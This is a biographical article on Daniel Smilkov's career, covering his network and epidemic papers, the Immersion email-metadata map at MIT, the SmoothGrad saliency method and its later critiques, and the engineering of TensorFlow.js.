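# The career of Daniel Smilkov, from the MIT Media Lab to Google and Lilac

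## Network research and the Immersion email map at MIT

Daniel Smilkov is a software engineer and researcher who builds tools for inspecting networks, machine-learning models and datasets. His earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is from 2010. He was a research assistant at the MIT Media Lab and earned a master's degree there in 2014. He then moved to Google, where his publications include SmoothGrad (2017), a method for explaining image classifiers, and TensorFlow.js (2019), a library for running machine learning in a web browser. He and a Google colleague, Nikhil Thorat, later founded Lilac, a startup for inspecting datasets. The data company Databricks bought Lilac in 2024.

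Much of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. A training procedure runs the program on a large set of examples, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. The finished program may work very well, but anyone who inspects it finds only a very long list of numbers. Interpretability is the study of how and why a trained model produces its outputs, and much of Smilkov's work at Google belongs to this field or is closely related to it.

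His earlier research was about networks in the everyday sense, meaning people, web pages or patents and the links between them.

### Rich clubs and epidemics

Before MIT, Smilkov seems to have worked in Skopje, at the Macedonian Academy of Sciences and Arts. The academy's address stands next to his MIT one on a 2014 paper with Ljupco Kocarev, who worked at the academy and at the computer science faculty of the university in Skopje. The two had been publishing together since at least 2011. (Smilkov also wrote two papers, in 2010 and 2011, with Han Zhao, Paolo Dettori and four others on routing the streams of group video calls directly between the participants' computers.)

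One of Smilkov's papers with Kocarev, *Rich-club and page-club coefficients for directed graphs* (2011), is about measuring whether the "elite" of a network link mainly to each other. Popular nodes have many links, so they will share some by chance. To account for this, researchers divide the number of links among the popular nodes by the number expected in a randomly rewired network where each node keeps the same number of links. A ratio above one means there is a real "rich club". This measure already existed for networks where links have no direction, and Smilkov and Kocarev extended it to links that point one way, like citations. They also added a version that ranks nodes by PageRank, Google's measure of importance, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

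Smilkov and Kocarev found clubs among physics papers and among US patents, but none in the email network of a large European research institution, which had 265,214 addresses. The nine addresses that heard from the most correspondents had no links to one another. Smilkov and Kocarev suggested that one or a few senior scientists manage each research group and rarely write to their counterparts elsewhere. That's plausible, but they couldn't check it because they knew nothing about the nodes except that they were email addresses.

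Their other interest was epidemics. *The influence of the network topology on epidemic spreading* (2011) was an early paper on the subject. Their fullest result came in *Beyond network structure* (2014), written with Hidalgo, Smilkov's MIT advisor. It starts from a standard model in which everyone is either healthy or infected. At each step, a healthy person may catch the disease from an infected contact, and an infected person recovers with a fixed probability, δ, and can then catch it again. Earlier work had given everyone the same chance of catching the disease. Smilkov, Hidalgo and Kocarev gave each person a separate susceptibility, β, and studied when a small outbreak grows.

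While infections are rare, the expected number of cases multiplies by a roughly constant factor at each step, and the outbreak grows if that factor is above one. In a network where people link up without regard to how well connected the other person is, the condition comes down to

⟨βk²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ > δ

where k is a person's number of contacts and the angle brackets mean an average over everybody. The square is there because contacts count twice: someone with twenty contacts has twenty chances to catch the disease and then twenty chances to pass it on. And since β sits *inside* the average with k², it matters a great deal who the susceptible people are.

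In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 people have two contacts each and 100 have twenty. One hundred of the 1,000 are highly susceptible (β = 0.1), the rest are much less so (β = 0.01), and δ is 0.5. If susceptibility is unrelated to contacts, the left-hand side is about 0.22 and the disease dies out. If the susceptible 100 all have two contacts, it falls to about 0.12. But if they are the 100 well-connected people, it rises to about 1.06, more than twice the 0.5 needed for the disease to persist. Average susceptibility is the same in all three cases, so a modeller who used only the average would wrongly predict that the disease dies out in the third.

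The paper also describes a subtler effect, which arises when susceptible people don't have more contacts than others but tend to mix with each other, as in a nursing home. Their cluster can then sustain an infection that would die out in the wider population. To illustrate this, Smilkov and colleagues used a record of face-to-face contacts among 225 students and teachers in a primary school. They made some people, chosen at random, ten times as susceptible as the others, then swapped people around step by step so that those with similar susceptibility were in contact with each other. Mild sorting raised both the growth factor and the share of people infected in the long run. Extreme sorting could raise the growth factor while confining the infection to a small group, so a high growth factor doesn't always mean a big epidemic. For vaccination, the researchers suggest looking for clusters of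 vulnerable people before vulnerable individuals whose contacts are mostly robust.

These results come from mathematics and simulation. The simulations used real school contacts but made-up susceptibilities, and the paper does not test its formula against an actual outbreak. It also assumes that people keep the same contacts while the disease spreads. *Large epidemic thresholds emerge in heterogeneous networks of heterogeneous nodes* (2015) restates the result about well-connected, susceptible people, then lets people change their contacts in response to the disease.

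According to the paper's statement of contributions, all three authors designed the research and wrote it up, and Smilkov developed the analytic tools and ran the simulations.

### How Immersion draws an inbox

At the Media Lab, Smilkov worked with César Hidalgo, the professor who headed its Macro Connections group. He and a fellow student, Deepak Jagdish, built Immersion, a website that turned a person's Gmail account into a map of the people in it.

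Email programs have shown people the same list, newest message first, for decades. In a talk at TEDxCambridge, *The Power of Metadata*, Jagdish and Smilkov (2013) compared this to a road trip on which the traveller sees only the patch of road under the car. They wanted a view organised around people, which required only metadata, the data about a message as opposed to its content. Immersion read the From, To, Cc and timestamp fields of each email, but not the subject line or body.

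Four fields sounds like very little, so here is a made-up inbox belonging to someone called Mira.

| Date | From | To | Cc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Mira | Ivo | Lena |
| 6 March | Ivo | Mira | Lena |
| 10 March | Lena | Mira, Ivo | |
| 2 June | Mira | Tom | |
| 9 June | Tom | Mira | Sara |

Each contact becomes a circle, and the circle's size depends on how many emails Mira and that person have exchanged. Ivo and Lena get three each, Tom two and Sara one. Mira needs no circle, because she is on every message. A line joins two contacts who have been on the same email with her, and it gets thicker with each further one, so a thick line joins Ivo to Lena and a thin one joins Tom to Sara. No line runs between the pairs. The map therefore falls into two separate groups, and Immersion gives each community its own colour. (The real site was stricter about who got a circle. TIME reported a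 minimum of three exchanged emails, which would have removed Tom and Sara.)

The timestamps show how the network developed over time. Mira's dealings with Ivo and Lena all fall in one week of March, and Tom's group appears only in June. Sara first appears on a message that Tom sent, and the tool uses messages like this to list the people each contact has introduced to the user. On stage, Smilkov clicked on Hidalgo in his own account, got a long list of introductions, and said he had learned something from it. The bar chart of his emails with Jagdish showed when the two met, when they started working together, and a tall spike at the launch.

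### What the map reveals, and what the owner has to add

Several people who tried Immersion in 2013 published what they saw. In *An MIT Project That Lets You Spy On Yourself*, Jacob Goldstein of National Public Radio (NPR), the US broadcaster, describes finding his colleagues in orange, his Brooklyn friends in purple and his college friends in brown, though he had chosen neither the colours nor the categories. The statistician Thomas Lumley reports a more surprising split in *Email metadata* (2013). The main clump of his contacts divided into statisticians on one side and epidemiology and genomics people on the other, and the latter group split again into those he had worked with in person in Seattle and those he knew only by email. Immersion showed this difference purely from who wrote to whom, since email headers don't record whether two people have ever met.

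Hidalgo could do something similar with a stranger's inbox. Abramson (2013), in *How A Look At Your Gmail Reveals The Power Of Metadata*, describes what he found when another NPR reporter gave him access to an account. He identified the reporter's girlfriend within minutes, saw that the couple had met four years earlier, and noticed that the reporter's son answered about two in five emails. He added that such patterns are close to unique, so they might identify a person even with the names removed.

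These stories are good evidence that email headers reveal the broad pattern of a person's life, but weaker evidence that a stranger can tell what the pattern means. Lumley's map showed coloured blobs, and Lumley had to explain that one of them was Seattle. Abramson pointed out that Gmail shows contacts' screen names, which helped. Jagdish opened the TEDx talk with a chart of only the dates of his sent mail. The second half of 2010 looked odd, and an office mate who saw the chart guessed correctly that he had been through a difficult time personally. But the office mate also knew that Jagdish had just started a job and so wasn't on holiday, which the chart alone could not have ruled out.

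The makers were fairly modest about the tool. Jagdish called it "a small step" in the talk, and the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Immersion*, describes it as a "visual data experiment". Neither phrase is a promise that the pictures reliably show anyone's relationships, though I would not read either as an admission of error.

### The launch and the surveillance debate

Immersion went live on 30 June 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks had shown how much telephone metadata the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. TIME reported that the team had begun work long before the leaks and did not intend the site as an overt comment on the NSA. The site drew more than 43,900 views between the Monday and the Tuesday after the launch, broke down for a while, and came back with a queue.

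The press and campaigners made the connection immediately. A Scientific American blog post recommended Immersion as an intuitive way to understand what the agency could see. The American Civil Liberties Union used it against politicians who argued that metadata reveals little and that police should not need a warrant to collect it. According to Pangburn in *Snoop on your own metadata with MIT's help*, however, the makers hoped to take the politics out of data mining and show ordinary users both its value and its drawbacks.

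Immersion is an inexact model of NSA surveillance. Abramson noted that, by the government's account, investigators saw only links between anonymous numbers, whereas Immersion shows names. But the agency could follow a trail for three "hops", to the contacts of a contact's contacts, while Immersion covers only one inbox. The site therefore supports the general claim that metadata is revealing, but shows little about what any particular NSA analyst could learn.

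Immersion's approach to privacy was to read only email headers, let users revoke its access to Gmail, and let them delete the metadata it had collected. TIME called permanent deletion "a pretty revolutionary idea". The code was not open source, as MyShadow's guide to the tool, *Immersion*, recorded, so users had to take it largely on trust that only headers were read. Every email header also describes at least two people, only one of whom had signed up, and letting that user delete the data doesn't address this problem.

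### Two theses from one tool

News reports tended to give Hidalgo the most credit. TIME wrote that he spearheaded the project, and Abramson called him its designer. Hidalgo's own *Projects* page, however, credits Smilkov and Jagdish with developing it as part of their master's degrees. It also says the pair re-engineered Place Pulse, a site that collects people's impressions of city streets by asking them to choose between two photographs.

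Each student wrote a thesis about Immersion. Jagdish's *IMMERSION* (2014) covers the design, the privacy questions and the lessons of the launch, along with Storyline, a timeline meant to detect important events in a person's life from email metadata. Smilkov's *Understanding email communication patterns* (2014) presents the tool as a way for people to reflect on their habits and, "hopefully", change them. It then moves from the single inbox to a large real-world email dataset, which Smilkov used to measure general email usage and examine email overload and trends in work-life balance. MIT awarded him a master of science (S.M.) in Media Arts and Sciences, though a colleague later called it a computer science degree.

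## Visual tools and SmoothGrad at Google

After finishing at MIT, Smilkov joined the visualization group at Google led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had earlier helped build Many Eyes, a website where anyone could chart data and share the result. The group belonged to Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research team, and Smilkov was publishing from there by 2016. In 2017 Viégas and Wattenberg co-founded People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google initiative on how people understand and use machine learning, and the group continued its work there.

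### Three tools for looking at networks

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, represents a neural network as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a multiplication. These graphs can be very big. *TensorFlow* (2016) describes an image classifier whose graph has over 36,000 nodes. The TensorFlow graph visualizer folds the nodes into a few large blocks and highlights blocks that have the same structure. The user sees a short chain of layers and can open any block. Smilkov is the second of nine authors, after Kanit Wongsuphasawat, on the paper about the visualizer, *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (2018).

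The TensorFlow Playground is a web page for beginners, in which a small neural network is trained to separate dots of two colours. The user chooses settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, then presses play and watches the network train. Each unit shows a small heatmap of its response to every point in the square. In the first layer these heatmaps mostly show straight divisions, which later layers combine into curves and islands. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) argue that experts make many of these choices by intuition, and that beginners can build the same intuition by playing, without writing code. Smilkov is the first of the five authors. The paper mentions onlookers gasping as a network failed on a spiral of dots, but it doesn't measure what anyone learned. Google built the tool into its machine-learning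 course, according to *GAN Lab* (2018), and the survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) calls it "a go-to tool".

The third tool, the Embedding Projector, draws embeddings as points in two or three dimensions. An embedding represents each word, song or image as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, so that similar items lie close together. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) imagine an engineer checking that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go". The user clicks on a point to list its neighbours and can switch between three views. One shows the directions in which the data vary most, and another tries to keep neighbours together. In the third, the user types two search terms, and the tool draws an axis from the average position of one set of matches to that of the other. Smilkov is the first of the paper's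 six authors.

He also co-wrote *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), in which twelve pathologists tried an image-search tool called SMILY and rated it more useful for diagnosis than a conventional interface.

### Why sensitivity maps look noisy

SmoothGrad is about single decisions: which pixels led a classifier to give this image this label?

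An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows, such as "gazelle" or "spoon", and answers with the class that scores highest. To see whether a pixel matters, one can ask how fast the gazelle score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. That rate is a slope, and the list of slopes for all the pixels is the gradient of the class score:

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

Here x is the image and S(x) is its gazelle score. A sensitivity map shows M as an image, with bright pixels where the slopes are steep.

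In practice these maps are disappointing. They tend to be brighter around the animal, but bright specks also cover the rest of the picture. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Nikhil Thorat, Been Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg accepted that the specks might be real, since a network could rely on pixels scattered all over an image. But they conjectured that the score fluctuates at tiny scales, so its slope at any exact image is largely accidental. Typical networks are built from functions with sharp corners, and ordinary training does not reward smooth slopes.

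To support this, they took one image and moved it gradually towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel swung sharply. Later research also describes gradients as noisy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that they come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. This doesn't settle the harder question of whether the noise is meaningless.

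### Averaging the slopes

If the slope at one image is an accident, the average slope over many nearby images should be more informative. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a sensitivity map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and its typical size is σ.

Take a made-up "image" with just one pixel, x, and the score

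S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

This is a straight line of slope 1 with a ripple added. The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but it oscillates so quickly that it dominates the slope, which is 1 + 10 cos(1000x). At x = 0 the slope is 11. At that slope, the score would rise by 1.1 when x goes from 0 to 0.1, but it actually rises by about 0.095.

Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 gives almost exactly 1, because the noise covers several full ripples and their positive and negative parts cancel. With σ = 0.0001, the noise would stay within a small part of one ripple, and the average would still be about 10.9. So the noise has to be wider than a ripple, but small enough that the noisy copies still count as the same image.

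A real run uses a limited number of samples. The slopes in the example vary around their mean by about 7, so an average of 50 has a typical error of 7/√50, or about 1, which is as large as the answer. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, a rate that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also cites for SmoothGrad in general. Reducing the error to 0.1 here would take about 5,000 samples. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a smoother-looking map can still contain a lot of sampling error.

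*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average converges to the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score at each image is an average over the surrounding images. In the example, the blurred function is x. This result makes SmoothGrad easier to interpret, but the map describes the blurred network, and people usually want to know about the original.

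### The 2017 tests

Smilkov and his co-authors tried the method on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and on a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, though the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

They then inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye. SmoothGrad's maps highlighted the object more consistently than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided BackProp, which discards negative signals passing back through the network, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on plain backgrounds. For photographs containing two recognisable things, such as a cat and a dog, SmoothGrad seemed best at separating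 the evidence for each. Training the network on noisy images sharpened the maps further.

The researchers judged all of this by eye. They acknowledged that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation" and called for better metrics. They also said the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

The paper also describes how much a map's appearance depends on choices made after the calculation. A few pixels have such extreme slopes that the rest of the map can look almost black unless the researcher caps those slopes. Some methods multiply the map by the original image, which makes the map look crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the crispness may come from the photograph. Multiplying also means that the map can never highlight a black ball if black counts as zero.

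### Sanity checks

The following year Been Kim, who co-wrote the SmoothGrad paper, contributed to a study that cast doubt on judging saliency maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains a network, it should change when the network does. In one test they replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

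Randomizing the network's weights barely changed Guided BackProp's maps. SmoothGrad did better. Its maps, like those of the plain gradient, changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. This result favors SmoothGrad but doesn't show that its maps are accurate, since a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues' more damaging result for the 2017 paper was that a simple edge detector, which doesn't use any network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People judging maps by eye like those that outline the object, but an outline is easy to get from the photograph alone. So the 200 images are weak evidence that SmoothGrad finds the pixels the network used.

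Adebayo and colleagues described their tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes *Sanity Checks*, reporting that the result of the network-randomizing test depends on the task and the data, and that even Guided BackProp passes on specially designed tasks.

### Removing pixels and retraining

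Kim also co-wrote the harshest test. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues ranked the pixels of every image by importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new classifier on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new classifier should do badly, because the useful pixels are gone. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen blanked-out pixels may fail just because they are unfamiliar. When a random 90% of pixels were blanked, the old network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell to 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on unaltered images.

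SmoothGrad did worse than ranking the pixels at random, and often worse than a single plain gradient, on all three image collections. But a variant that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random. This variant doesn't appear in the SmoothGrad paper, but Hooker and colleagues note that it was the default in the released code, so anyone who kept that default may have used a better method than the published one.

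The one-pixel example helps explain the difference. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and the average squared slope is 51, of which 1 comes from the line and 50 from the ripple. The squared variant therefore measures mostly the ripple that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the slopes and so measures only the ripple, did about equally well in the benchmark. This casts some doubt on the conjecture that the fluctuations are "essentially meaningless". The slope at any one point may still be an accident, but how much it fluctuates seems to carry information about whether the pixel matters.

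This conclusion is only as good as the benchmark, which has several weaknesses:

- Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 samples, while the SmoothGrad paper saw improvement up to about 50. More samples might have helped, though 15 were enough for the squared variant.
- The retrained classifier is a different network from the one whose decisions the map explains. It can also pick up clues from *where* pixels are missing, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.
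- A pixel can have a large negative score for "cat" because it is evidence for "dog". Ranking from highest to lowest leaves such pixels in place, and the new classifier can learn from them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this makes good methods look bad.

The last objection seems especially relevant to SmoothGrad, since the 2017 maps of photographs ignored the sign of the slopes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring single gradients, which removes the sign without any averaging, and this did only slightly better than random. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the others, but Hooker and colleagues had tried that too and found that it barely distinguished the methods.

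### Noise outside the range

Another criticism is that SmoothGrad's noise can push pixel values outside their valid range. For example, adding noise to a nearly white pixel can raise it above the maximum, producing a value that did not occur in the network's training data. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad's 20% noise to 1,000 photographs and found that about 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range. Adding more samples doesn't help, because the same share of their pixel values will be out of range.

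Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, lower for pixels near the limits. It produced cleaner-looking maps and scored higher on sparseness, a measure of how far a map concentrates on a few pixels. On one standard network, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, SmoothGrad 0.533 and the plain gradient 0.542.

Zhou and colleagues concede that such metrics judge explanations only indirectly, and that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise in place. Their formula adds no noise to a pixel exactly at the limit. The problem is real, but its size is unclear because the 12.6% figure counts unfamiliar inputs without measuring how much they distort the map.

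The choice of σ causes problems even within the valid range. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking gradients exaggerates fine detail while averaging over noise suppresses it. Together they leave a middle band of detail, and σ determines which band. Two people who choose different noise levels may therefore get different explanations of the same decision, with no obvious way to tell which is right.

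### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies get around the lack of ground truth by building images in which the informative pixels are known. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used 8×8 images with a four-pixel shape hidden in them, and CLEVR-XAI, a set of realistic computer-drawn scenes of metal and rubber objects. The table shows how much the map overlaps with the correct pixels and how often the map's brightest pixel was a correct one. Higher is better for both.

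| Task | Overlap: plain gradient | Overlap: SmoothGrad | Brightest pixel correct: plain gradient | Brightest pixel correct: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brightens the background | 0.201 | 0.181 | 67% | 58% |
| Shape multiplies the background | 0.090 | 0.165 | 30% | 45% |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.225 | 0.242 | 77% | 76% |
| CLEVR-XAI scenes | 0.124 | 0.179 | 28% | 11% |

On the CLEVR-XAI scenes, SmoothGrad had the best overlap of all the methods, but its brightest pixel was correct less often than a random one (16%). Perhaps averaging spreads the map over more of each object and blurs its peak. The result comes from a short late-breaking paper by one author, who was mainly testing a new method. The paper also assumes that the network uses the pixels it should. If the network had learned a shortcut from the background, an accurate map would score badly.

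*Playing the network backward* (2026) is more favourable to SmoothGrad, which beat the plain gradient on all eight of the paper's measures. The share of maps whose brightest pixel lay on the target rose from 56% with the plain gradient to 79% with SmoothGrad. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, reached 84%.

Results like these may depend heavily on how the test works. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared other kinds of saliency map on breast MRI scans by removing the regions each map marked as important. When they painted those regions black, the maps did about as well as random guesses. When they made the network ignore the regions instead, the maps clearly beat random guesses. They didn't test SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad's scores come from tests that involve similar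 choices.

Researchers still use the method in much the form that Smilkov and his co-authors gave it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies it with about 50 samples and 5 to 20% noise to clean up maps of which pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction. Like the 2017 paper, it leaves open whether the noise being removed reflects real features of the model.

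## TensorFlow.js, Know Your Data and the partnership with Nikhil Thorat

Nikhil Thorat co-authored the Embedding Projector and SmoothGrad papers with Smilkov, and from 2017 the two led projects together. Thorat had earlier worked on the infrastructure behind Google's image search, according to his O'Reilly (2018) conference biography. He has said that he and Smilkov met on the PAIR team, but PAIR only began in 2017, and they had published the Embedding Projector paper with colleagues in November 2016. Thorat was probably using the later name for the same group. In August 2017 he and Smilkov still signed a Google blog post as members of the "Big Picture Team", while presenting their work as part of PAIR.

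Thorat says they also learn differently, with Smilkov reading the documentation first and Thorat trying things until they work. O'Reilly lists both men as lead engineers on TensorFlow.js, and the 2019 paper about the library lists them first among its twenty authors and marks them as equal contributors.

### From a hackathon project to an official library

TensorFlow.js began as a hackathon project. InfoQ's *Tensorflow with Javascript Brings Deep Learning to the Browser* (2018) traces it to the success of the TensorFlow Playground, which had shown how much people liked training a network on a web page. The first public version, deeplearn.js, came out in August 2017. In *Harness the Power of Machine Learning in Your Browser with Deeplearn.js*, Thorat and Smilkov (2017) said they wanted to open machine learning to as many people as possible. Some earlier browser libraries were slow because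 they did all their arithmetic in ordinary JavaScript, and others could run a trained network but not train one. deeplearn.js could train networks as well as run them, and it used the graphics processing unit (GPU) for speed.

In March 2018 Google made deeplearn.js part of TensorFlow. It became the lower level of TensorFlow.js, which does the arithmetic, and the team added a higher level for assembling networks from ready-made layers, modelled on the Python library Keras. *Introducing TensorFlow.js* (Gordon and Robinson, 2018) describes the demonstration Smilkov and Thorat gave at the launch, in which they trained a model to control a Pac-Man game through a webcam. They started from a network already trained on other images and retrained it on a small amount of webcam data, so the training was short enough for a talk.

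### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. GPUs are good at this because they do many small calculations at once. For security reasons, browsers don't give web pages direct access to the GPU, but they do offer WebGL, a standard for drawing graphics. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2019) explain in *TensorFlow.js* that the library gets its speed by writing arithmetic as WebGL drawing operations, which run on the GPU.

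It stores each array as a texture, which in a game would be the image on a wall or a face. Here each pixel holds a number instead of a colour. To multiply two arrays, the library has the GPU draw a new texture the size of the answer. A small program called a fragment shader, which normally computes the colour of one pixel, computes one number of the answer instead. The GPU runs a copy of the shader for every pixel in parallel.

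Suppose the first array has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The copy for the top-right pixel reads the first row of the first array and the second column of the second, and computes 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The other three copies compute 19, 43 and 50 at the same time. Because the copies can't share memory, the one for the top-left pixel has to read 1 and 2 again. The repeated reading takes little time here but a lot when the arrays have millions of entries. Smilkov and colleagues say this lack of shared memory is part of the reason WebGL is 3 to 10 times slower than CUDA, Nvidia's system for general calculation on its GPUs.

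Textures are two-dimensional, but the arrays in an image classifier often have four dimensions: image, row, column and colour channel. The library therefore includes a compiler that converts an entry's four coordinates into the position of a pixel. It ignores any dimension of length one, so a 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 array becomes a 3 × 2 texture. This shortcut alone made models about 1.3 times faster on average.

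Getting results back from the GPU is awkward because a page's JavaScript normally shares a single thread with the page's layout and its response to clicks, and the page freezes if that thread waits. When a program calls an operation, TensorFlow.js adds it to the GPU's queue, usually in under a millisecond, and returns a placeholder for the result. The program can use the placeholder in further operations before the numbers are available. When the program needs the numbers, the library has to read them as pixels, and WebGL's only command for that makes the page wait. To avoid this on newer devices, the library puts a marker, called a fence, in the queue behind the work. It checks now and then whether the GPU has passed the fence, and reads the pixels only after it has.

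Developers also have to manage some memory themselves, because JavaScript automatically frees memory that a program has stopped using, but not the memory in WebGL textures. One pass through a network creates many intermediate arrays, and a program that never frees them will slow down and may crash. Developers can dispose of arrays one at a time, or wrap a calculation in a function called `tidy`, which keeps the final result and disposes of everything else. The library keeps the discarded textures for reuse, since the next pass usually needs the same sizes.

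Training also requires gradients, here the slopes of the network's error with respect to each adjustable number. The library has a rule for the slope of each basic operation and chains the rules together, so the developer only has to write the forward calculation. One example in the 2019 paper fits a line, wx + b, to the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 7). If w and b both start at zero, the mean squared error is 21 and its slopes are −25 for w and −8 for b. Subtracting 0.01 times each slope from its number gives w = 0.25 and b = 0.08, and the error falls to about 14.7. Many more such steps bring the line close to the exact fit, 2x − 1.

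In deeplearn.js, a developer had to define the whole training calculation before any of it ran, whereas TensorFlow.js starts each operation as soon as the code reaches it. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the older style can run faster, but the newer one is much easier to debug.

Developers can also import a model already trained in Python. A conversion script removes the operations used only in training and splits the model's weights into 4-megabyte files, which browsers can store for the next visit. Rounding the weights can shrink the files to a quarter of their size.

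### How much faster it was

Smilkov and colleagues timed MobileNet, a compact image classifier, on a single 224 × 224 pixel image and averaged 100 runs. They also tested Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, usually on a server. In Node.js, TensorFlow.js passes the work to ordinary TensorFlow.

| Method | Hardware | Time per image | Speed relative to plain JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
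| Plain JavaScript | 2014 MacBook Pro | 3,426 ms | 1× |
| Node.js on the main processor | 2014 MacBook Pro | 87 ms | 39× |
| Browser with WebGL | 2014 MacBook Pro, Intel Iris Pro graphics | 49 ms | 71× |
| Browser with WebGL | Desktop, GTX 1080 graphics card | 5 ms | 685× |
| Node.js with CUDA | Desktop, GTX 1080 graphics card | 3 ms | 1,105× |

On the laptop, WebGL sped up the classifier from one image every three and a half seconds to about twenty a second, which is fast enough to keep up with a webcam. The paper's text describes both laptop speedups as two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the measured factors were 71 and 39. The speedups of 685 and 1,105 compare a desktop graphics card with plain JavaScript on a five-year-old laptop, so some of the gain comes from the better machine.

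Comparisons on the same hardware are more useful. On the laptop, MobileNet ran faster in the browser using the graphics chip than in ordinary TensorFlow using the main processor. On the GTX 1080, it took 5 ms in the browser and 3 ms with CUDA, a smaller gap than the 3- to 10-fold difference the researchers report more generally. But MobileNet is one small network, and larger ones may behave differently.

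### Why the browser, and what it cost

Smilkov and colleagues worked in the browser for three main reasons. A web page is easy to share because visitors don't have to install anything. Its interactivity suits teaching. It can also use the device's camera, microphone and motion sensors while the data stay on the device.

They had some evidence for the first two. Teachable Machine, a site where visitors train an image classifier with their webcam, drew over 450,000 unique visits. The makers of ml5, a library for artists and students, found that installation was the first barrier for beginners and built on TensorFlow.js to remove it. Both examples are evidence of demand, but they don't show how much anyone learned.

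An example of the third is Mood.gg Desktop, a student's program that recognised the player's character in the game Overwatch from the screen and chose music to match. All the recognition happened on the player's computer. The library makes this kind of privacy possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a web page that runs a model locally can also upload the webcam pictures. Most visitors couldn't tell if it did, so they have to trust the site's owner.

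The researchers acknowledged that they had put ease of use and adding missing features ahead of speed, and that WebGL behaved differently from one device to another. They cite figures showing that the library could run on 99% of desktop computers but only 52% of Android devices. Many Android devices were old and had no GPU.

Some Android phones caused a more serious problem. Programs often add a tiny number, such as 0.00000001, before taking a logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Mobile Chrome accepted 32-bit numbers but passed them to hardware that could store only 16 bits. The tiny number was rounded to zero without warning, so it no longer prevented the error. The team fixed this by using a larger number on those devices.

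### The library in 2026

TensorFlow.js still has many users but gets little new development. DepScope's *@tensorflow/tfjs* dates the last release of the main package, version 4.22.0, to 21 October 2024. In spring 2026, *@tensorflow/tfjs* on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, showed about 1.3 million downloads in a month and 8,947 code repositories that depend on the package. Download counts include automated installations, so they are a poor guide to how many people use it. GitStar records a change to the code as late as 17 April 2026, so Google had not completely abandoned the project.

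In July 2026, Google announced LiteRT.js, which runs models in Google's .tflite format. Google calls it an "evolution from TensorFlow.js" and reports speeds up to three times those of other web runtimes. It attributes TensorFlow.js's slowness to "JavaScript-based kernels", a loose description of the WebGL version, which does its heavy arithmetic in shaders. LiteRT.js uses WebGPU, a standard designed for general calculation as well as drawing. Smilkov and colleagues had expected WebGPU to give better results than WebGL.

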